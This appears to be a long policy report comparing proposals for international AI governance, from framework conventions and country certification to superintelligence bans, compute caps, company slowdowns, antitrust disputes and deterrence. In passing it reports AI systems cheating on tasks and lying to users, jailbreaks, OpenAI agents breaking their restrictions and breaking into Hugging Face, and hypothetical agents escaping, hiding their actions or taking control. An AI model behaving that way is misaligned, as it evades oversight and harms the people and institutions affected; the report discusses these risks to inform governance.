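When Singapore's Balakrishnan suggested a UN framework convention in September 2026, he said it was too late to call for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake for companies with frontier models. He compared the safeguards he wanted to traffic lights, which drivers understand the same way in New York and Beijing. Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan also called for a common legal framework in his UN speech, Garekar reports.

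Balakrishnan said that the world might need a new institution to set technical standards for AI, and gave the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the IAEA as examples. The ITU coordinates radio frequencies and publishes standards for telecommunications equipment. The IAEA sets standards too, but it also sends inspectors to check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. A body modeled on the ITU might give every AI developer the same test for dangerous abilities. The United States and China would find it much harder to accept one modeled on the IAEA, which could send foreign inspectors into their data centers.

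Two years earlier, Cass-Beggs and colleagues worked out a more detailed version for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Their convention would commit states to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and make the largest decisions about it in a way that represents everyone. It would create a conference of the parties and leave most other institutions to later protocols, so that states could sign it quickly.

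The first protocol would deal with catastrophic risks. Each state would have to enforce common safety standards, cooperate with verification, and prevent anyone under its control from building a system that posed an unacceptable risk to the world. The rules for a given system would depend on its assessed risk.

| Risk to global public safety | What the protocol would allow |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Each government decides its own rules |
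| Manageable | Developers and users need a license that meets common standards, which could include outside evaluation and protection of weights |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may build and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build the system until adequate safeguards exist |

A scientific commission would estimate the risks, and a political council would decide how much risk to accept. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, although it should eventually apply everywhere.

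Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that the council look to other dangerous industries when it sets the limits. Their example is nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core typically has to be below one in 10,000 per year. That limit would be lenient for a global catastrophe. If twenty developers each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 2%.

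The design also depends on risk estimates that scientists cannot yet make reliably. Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that the methods are at an early stage, and recommend using the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range. This would encourage developers to produce better evidence, since uncertainty would push their models into a stricter tier. But experts disagree so widely about advanced AI that the most cautious estimate might put every new frontier model in the top tier. The protocol would then prohibit all of them, and the main dispute would be over whose estimates count as reasonable.

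### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues rely on trade restrictions to make the minimum binding. They propose an International AI Organization that would work with national regulators to set minimum standards for civilian AI. Each country would write the standards into its own law. The organization would check whether the law met the standards and whether the country could enforce it, and would certify the countries that passed. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified ones. They could also stop selling AI chips and models to uncertified countries.

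The main precedent is aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It leaves enforcement to governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight doesn't meet the international standards, it can prohibit that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China and the EU have related policies, so a country that wants its airlines to reach the largest markets has to make sure its regulator meets the standards.

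Trager and colleagues suggest three kinds of national license for AI. The first would cover models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10^24 FLOP. Scher's group would ban training altogether above that level. The second would cover companies that train large models. The third would cover data centers with more than perhaps 1,000 advanced chips. These data centers would have to turn away unlicensed AI companies and report customers training frontier models.

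Governments fear that foreign inspectors would steal their companies' secrets. Certifying countries and leaving companies to national regulators would ease that fear, because an American regulator would inspect OpenAI. Countries that couldn't afford a regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies for them. Aviation offers a precedent for such help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff and help fix a serious safety concern.

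Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. The penalties would then already be in every member's law, and governments would have to act to avoid applying them. Under most treaties, governments have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would prefer that another did it. But if one large market left, others could drop the condition or leave too.

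The trade restrictions would be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. Officials can see where an airliner comes from, but they can't tell by inspecting a car part whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The members' bargaining power would depend on who joined. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up products that relied on American AI, and many would probably decide that the ban hurt them more than it hurt the Americans.

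The proposal leaves out systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to be slower. They hoped states could agree on the organization's structure within six months of a global summit. Three years after the first AI safety summit, no such organization exists.

### Law that already applies

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology executives' warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Lawyers could build on customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. Under it, a state must take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from causing serious harm in other countries. An arbitration tribunal applied a version of this rule in 1941, when it held Canada responsible for smelter fumes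 that had damaged farmland in Washington State.

Applied to AI, the rule could require the United States to take reasonable care that American companies' agents don't attack foreign hospitals. But governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace, and no court has decided what reasonable care means for a developer of frontier models. A treaty could settle both points. It could specify, for instance, that a state taking reasonable care requires testing before internal use and reports break-ins within three days.

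The UN General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, and no state could veto the request. The assembly requested one on climate change, and in 2025 the court found that states have a customary duty to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. Such opinions aren't binding, and one on AI might take years, but it could strengthen the bargaining position of countries that have no frontier companies.

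Governments could do some of this work without a treaty. Trager and colleagues point out that the organization they propose would not need treaty powers, since its influence would come from national trade laws. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, also began without a treaty.

### Would the floor become a ceiling?

Some critics worry that a global minimum would end up limiting what governments can demand. Once a standard exists, companies can argue that anything stricter is unnecessary, and a cautious government would have to explain why it requires more than other countries do.

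Aviation suggests that this isn't inevitable. Many countries use the international standards as a baseline and add their own requirements. In 2015, an airliner crashed in the Sinai desert shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh airport in Egypt. The United Kingdom stopped all flights to and from the airport, and it didn't have to wait for an international finding against Egypt to do so.

Other standards have limited what countries can do. Trager and colleagues note that the testing system of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, forbids countries to repeat one another's tests. This keeps governments from using tests to obstruct imports. In AI, the same rule could stop a country from checking a model that a lax foreign laboratory had approved. World trade law can have a similar effect. The EU's ban on hormone-treated beef was stricter than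 international food standards, and in 1998 the EU lost a dispute over it because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment.

An AI treaty could reduce this danger by stating that parties may set stricter rules and repeat any safety test, and by protecting those rules from challenge under trade agreements. Such a clause would make the treaty less attractive to companies that support it because they want a single set of rules.

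### Would the minimum be too weak to matter?

A more serious worry is that nearly 200 governments could agree only on duties that change nothing. The Council of Europe's convention partly supports this worry, since it lets each party decide how to treat most private companies. The Paris Declaration uses firmer language on testing and shutdown but is not binding.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) propose a hybrid framework convention that would cover AI broadly but also include specific duties, and ways to implement them, on issues where states already converge. They call this imperfect but think it may be the most workable option. Incident reporting looks like a good candidate for such a duty, because it costs little and many governments have already endorsed it in some form. Governments could add harder duties in later protocols, such as stopping a release when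 a test produces an agreed result.

Trager and colleagues answer the objection differently. In their approach, a smaller group could start without everyone's consent, set a demanding standard, and use access to its markets to draw others in. The group could begin with the states behind the Finnish-Norwegian call, though it would then lack the United States and China. Britain may try to bring more countries together. According to Stanciuc, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

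How much a weak minimum would help depends on the danger. The most careful developers already test their models and publish some of the results, so a modest legal duty would mainly affect their less careful competitors. That could be worthwhile because one poorly secured model can do harm everywhere. A modest duty to report would also have given Australia an earlier warning. But no common test yet shows that a highly capable model will stay under control, and a treaty that certified such models using easier tests could make governments overconfident.

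## The case for a treaty that prohibits or pauses superintelligence

Supporters of a prohibition argue that safety duties are not enough because nobody yet knows how to reliably align or control superintelligence, a single failure could be irreversible, and testing duties would not stop companies from building it. They use "superintelligence" in its usual sense, not the US government's new one. They conclude that any agreement must at least commit its parties not to build superintelligence until researchers can show that it is safe.

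### The premises and who disputes them

Aligning an AI system means making it pursue the goals its developers intend. Engineers can't write those goals into the code, because a model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that an automated training process sets. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody understands those numbers well enough to be sure how a model will act in situations unlike its training. They add that developers still fail at easier problems. Users can trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to stop them.

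These failures show that current methods are unreliable, but not that better ones will come too late. Some AI companies hope to use AI to develop better methods. OpenAI once had a team with that goal, and it is a key focus of a team at Anthropic. If the plan worked, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that an early system might be too weak to solve the problem, while a stronger one might be dangerous.

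Supporters reject the usual approach to safety because they believe the harm could be irreversible. Aviation regulators learn from crashes, but people might not be able to correct a superintelligence that had already taken control. Estimates of this danger vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most thought the chance was lower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilization at 10% to 25%. These figures are personal judgments that nobody has a way to test.

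Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, with people keeping control by fairly ordinary means, and would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI. Others, including Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, want to speed up defensive technology. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might get the new tools first.

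The premise about testing is true of most existing rules. The EU AI Act, for instance, sets no upper limit on the size of a training run. But a safety treaty could include a stopping rule, and the protocol that Cass-Beggs and colleagues designed would forbid systems with unacceptable risks. The disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof. Under a safety treaty, a project usually continues unless an assessor finds it too dangerous, whereas a prohibition would stop it until scientists had shown that it was safe. Since no test can yet show whether superintelligence would be safe, the choice of default could determine whether anyone builds it.

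The conclusion also depends on how much risk people will accept. Scher and colleagues say that a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable in any other field, and that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million could accept that standard and still prefer a safety treaty.

### The 2025 statement and the Sanders bill

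In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, including AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The list of signatories shows that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else. But the statement doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or how governments would enforce the prohibition, so people could sign it without accepting a particular treaty.

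On September 3, 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill with the same aim. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to urge an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

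A company that broke the ban could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development abroad.

The bill's definition of superintelligence may be much broader than its title suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models already match people at many tasks, so a court could decide that the ban covers products already on sale. The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics". Many current models can deceive people, and Roll Call reports that this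 ability is one of those characteristics, along with the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction.

Employees of several AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Trump opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and neither chamber appears to have acted on it by early December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

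Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so the case for prohibition depends on a treaty.

### A draft treaty, article by article

Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty in November 2025 with fifteen articles, many modeled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. They describe the draft's numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

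Article I of the draft treaty commits each party not to develop, deploy or seek superintelligence, and not to permit work that materially advances toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that any unauthorized training beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser would need to prove only that the developer had exceeded those limits without authorization.

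Under Article III, the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, acts by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the technical body below it. In an emergency, the technical body's director can change a compute threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Other parties may suggest amendments to the treaty but can't vote on them. A two-member council could act quickly if its members agreed, but other governments would be accepting limits that the United States and China could change without their consent.

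Article IV sets the training limits, including a lower one for further training of models that developers have already built.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and permission from US and Chinese inspectors |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exception |
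| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exception |

A developer whose run needs permission must let officials review its code and data, and inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing at the site. An American company would need a Chinese inspector's written approval for a run smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-R1. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

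Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. The parties would also register these chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 because that many H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and operators would have to switch off any whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

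Articles VIII and IX restrict research, which is probably the hardest part of the draft for scientists to accept. Parties would have to prohibit research on better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. The ban would also cover publishing, teaching and funding this research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

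Scher and colleagues think these restrictions are necessary because better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would match what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves today. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then train, in a week, a model that the treaty was meant to prevent.

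Much of the relevant work would be hard to detect even under a research ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the computing power of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Researchers often need far more chips to test whether an idea works at scale, which would make their work easier to detect. Scher expects criminal penalties to reduce total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative.

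Article X of the treaty draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. The council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so under the current text, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Inspectors might also be unable to find a hidden project.

When one party suspects another of a violation, Article XI gives the accused 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council can then require more monitoring, demand that the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Under Article XII, a state could go further by sabotaging a project with a cyberattack, seizing its chips, or bombing its data centers. These actions must be proportionate and normally a last resort, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

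Article XII also applies to states that haven't joined the treaty, but a treaty can't remove the rights of non-members. The draft bases the article on the right of self-defense, which the UN Charter recognizes "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run comes close to an armed attack. Bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country could also start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues defend including the article on the grounds that open threats deter better than vague ones.

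Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the limits need changing, and Article XIV provides for a review conference every three years. Under Article XV, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, three times what Finke recommends, and give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. A government leaving because it no longer trusted the others would have little reason to comply.

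AI progress has also weakened the draft's assumption that existing models can't contribute much to building superintelligence. That seemed true in August 2025, so Scher and colleagues could concentrate on training. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, or perhaps all of it, when an agreement took effect. Governments would then need to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. The 2025 draft was designed to avoid controls on use because they would require more invasive monitoring.

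### A conditional pause, a compute cap or a ban

Some people who worry about superintelligence would rather not stop development yet. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a conditional treaty under which a network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of large training projects and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. Little would be lost if the danger never appeared, and governments that disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe could still agree on how to respond to signs of one.

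Companies have already made voluntary promises to stop development under certain conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if its technology went beyond what it could operate safely. It also reports that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had broken their restrictions in July 2026. A conditional treaty would need an indisputable signal that reached the right officials early enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If the first clear sign came from a finished model, that model would still exist after training was paused.

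A global cap on training compute avoids this problem because it applies before anyone has evidence of danger. It also gives companies a number they can plan around, but that number is hard to choose. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, suggested a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in Scher's draft. The higher cap would disrupt much less business, but would leave far less margin for safety if a model trained below the cap turned out to be dangerous.

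Others want a ban on superintelligence itself. Andrea Miotti leads ControlAI, a campaign group whose 2024 plan *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". A ban would prohibit the dangerous system directly, however much compute it takes to build. But a developer could deny that its next model would be superintelligent, so enforcement requires limits that apply earlier and are easier to measure.

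A treaty could prohibit particular abilities on the way to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, calls for a halt to the most dangerous ones, "in particular recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He combines this with licensing and liability for AI companies, which supporters of a safety treaty also want. Leading companies already use AI to write code, so regulators would have to decide when ordinary use of AI in research becomes self-improvement.

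The conditional treaty looks like the easiest of these approaches to sign, but also the hardest to use in time. A compute cap can take effect earlier, but it controls only one of the things that make AI more capable. A ban needs much of the system that Scher and colleagues describe, or another way to detect forbidden work before it succeeds.

### Would a safety treaty license the race?

Critics of a safety treaty worry that it would give companies official permission to race. A company could test its models, protect their weights, report every accident and still build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reject licensing as a solution because regulators and international standards bodies don't know how to align advanced AI either.

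The objection is strongest against a treaty that has no stopping rule. If every project that completes the paperwork can go ahead, stricter paperwork may slow the race a little but won't end it. Companies that have spent heavily to comply might also lobby against a later ban.

Supporters of a safety treaty reply that a prohibition needs institutions that don't yet exist, and that modest duties are a way to build them. The licenses that Trager and colleagues propose for large data centers would give governments part of the register that a ban requires. Reporting rules would create contacts between regulators and give them practice in handling secrets. Scher and colleagues' plan for reaching their own treaty supports this reply. It starts with a joint US-Chinese declaration, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries negotiate the ban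 only after these steps.

Nuclear history offers some support for both sides. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than a decade before the nuclear non-proliferation treaty gave it the job of inspecting most of the world's civilian nuclear programs. That treaty would have been harder to negotiate without an inspection agency. But France and China tested their first nuclear weapons in the years between. The world survived a few more nuclear powers, but supporters of a prohibition think a similar delay would be too risky with superintelligence, because the world might not survive even one.

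A safety treaty could answer part of this objection by including from the start the power to stop training, even if the parties disagreed about when to use it. A register of chips and a tested procedure for pausing would be useful for a future prohibition. A treaty limited to disclosure and voluntary evaluation would contribute much less.

### What delay would cost

The most obvious objection to a halt is that advanced AI could save lives. If superintelligence could cure cancer, millions of people would die of a curable disease during a twenty-year halt. Economic growth would also slow, and poor countries might lose the most from a long delay.

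Supporters reply that a halt would not stop the AI that medicine needs most. Casar said his bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Aguirre says that controllable tools can still cure diseases. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and would encourage research on specialized ones, for instance in diagnosis and drug discovery. A model that only predicts protein shapes could therefore keep improving, but a general-purpose model that reads the literature, forms hypotheses and plans experiments could improve little, if at all. Nobody knows how much of AI's future medical value will come from each kind.

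How long a pause could last and still save lives depends on the size of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, and that a pause would eliminate a 10% chance that it would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. That is 820 million expected deaths, or almost 14 years of deaths at the current rate, so a pause shorter than that would save lives on average. If the chance of extinction were 1%, the pause would have to be shorter than about 16 months.

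On these assumptions, a 20-year pause would be justified only if it removed a risk of about 15%. More realistic assumptions would both strengthen and weaken the case for a pause. Delay would cause fewer deaths than assumed here, because superintelligence wouldn't end all deaths at once and specialized AI would save some people during the pause. But a pause might also fail to make superintelligence safe, in which case the delay would cause deaths without removing the danger.

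The calculation also leaves out future generations. Philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, if we count all the people who might live later. For the many people who don't accept that way of counting, the length of a justified pause depends much more on how likely a catastrophe is and how quickly researchers could reduce the danger.

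Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would do economic and political harm, but they don't estimate how much. It would hurt the AI industry and financial markets, end the US lead in AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. These losses would not make a halt wrong if the danger were as great as its supporters believe, but they would give powerful companies and investors a reason to resist it.

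Governments could also abuse the power to monitor researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues reply that the current race could lead to a worse concentration of power, because a company that managed to control a superintelligence might leave it in the hands of one to ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. However, the draft gives final authority to only two governments, one of which already censors political speech and research.

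## The case for starting with the few states and companies at the frontier

A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable models, so a deal among those companies or between their two governments could cover the frontier without waiting for nearly 200 states. This is a reason to start with a narrow agreement, but a permanent world authority that left the final decisions to Washington and Beijing would be hard to defend.

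The main attraction of starting with a few states and companies is speed. The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 and had not taken effect more than two years later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the slowness of political institutions with the pace of AI progress, noting that models that could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

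A small group might also accept stricter duties, because its members don't have to weaken the text to get the most reluctant government to sign. They could then open the agreement to others. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom did this with nuclear tests in 1963. After years of failed talks on a complete ban, they took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree to end their tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty spread quickly among states that had no bombs to test, and more than 100 later joined. But France and China, which were building their own arsenals, refused. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

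### From incident warnings to limits

The United States and China have already agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents. Supporters of a bilateral approach would build on these in stages, starting with warnings because they require little trust. If an American company's AI agent escaped into Chinese networks, both governments would want Chinese engineers to know how to stop it, and the United States would give away little by telling them.

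In the next stage, the two governments could run the same tests on their own companies' models and compare results without handing over any model. But comparing results on whether a model can break into a power station would show each government how good the other's models are at it. They might therefore begin with tests for loss of control, such as whether an agent hides what it is doing, since neither gains much from keeping those methods secret.

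The governments would agree on limits last. They could notify each other of large training runs, then agree to stop any run whose model failed a shared test, or to cap compute. By then, their officials would have worked together on real incidents and would understand each other's test results.

The third step of Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that the United States should maintain its export controls while it seeks coordination with China. Chinese leaders could reasonably see this as an attempt to halt the race while they are behind.

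Cold War history is a mixed guide to how long the stages might take. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban that August, but they didn't limit their numbers of nuclear missiles until May 1972. Amodei's timetable is much shorter. In September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is even roughly right, taking nine years to get from warnings to limits would be far too slow. The two governments might also stop at warnings, which require few concessions and let both leaders claim progress.

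### Companies that slow down together

Companies can act sooner than governments. In the first of the two essays, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI systems were increasingly building the next generation of AI and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wants companies to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable.

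Amodei also argues that a slowdown makes sense now but didn't in 2023, when others first proposed one. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

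His first step is for each company to give outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Without these evaluators, rivals would have to trust a company's promise to slow down. His second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.

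Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to match it. More than 1,100 AI workers had also asked the US government to help pace development, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. Trump resisted a slowdown, and on September 29 he and six AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

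In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that include alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

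A six-week delay may be a real sacrifice for Anthropic but make little difference to the world, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors don't have to wait. Fudan University, in Shanghai, has published an account of a proposal that tries to avoid this problem by having frontier laboratories in several countries stop at the same time and on the same conditions, with effective verification.

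Others object to letting companies set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown agreed among the leaders could protect their lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He therefore doubts that it helps much for other companies to copy them while everyone keeps racing toward superintelligence.

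Amodei doesn't treat company action as sufficient. His November essay calls for US legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development. He wants the federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further.

### The antitrust dispute

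Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements. They say the agreement would make their paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

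The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, which Stan (2026) sets out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs call this an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

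Sincere concern about safety may not be much of a defense for AI companies accused of violating antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court replied that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous. Much depends on what the AI companies agreed to do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, so a company that independently delays its own model doesn't violate it. Companies can also do much safety research together. A shared test that every model should pass before release would be easier to defend than a promise not to release models before a certain date.

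The companies have sought protection from antitrust law in Washington. In Congress, senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Companies also asked federal regulators for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration called the effort "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

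Some lawyers think the companies need less help with antitrust law than they claim. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether safety cooperation among competitors fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from antitrust agencies.

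The Justice Department can give companies guidance in advance on whether it would challenge a plan, but this doesn't stop customers and other private plaintiffs from suing. The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection by giving companies that join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement a defense against antitrust suits. An American waiver would still leave them exposed in Europe, where, as Constantin notes, no equivalent is available.

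A law that sets the same limit for every company avoids most of these antitrust problems, since each company can obey it without agreeing on anything with its rivals. Companies may also lobby together for such a law. The antitrust dispute is therefore a reason to move from company promises to government rules fairly soon, even for people who trust the companies.

### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to restrain one another without signing anything. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Suppose China learned that an American project was close to superintelligence. The system would endanger China's survival if the Americans lost control of it, and could let them dominate China if they kept control. China would therefore try to disable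 the project before it succeeded, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. Knowing this, neither government would rush to build superintelligence.

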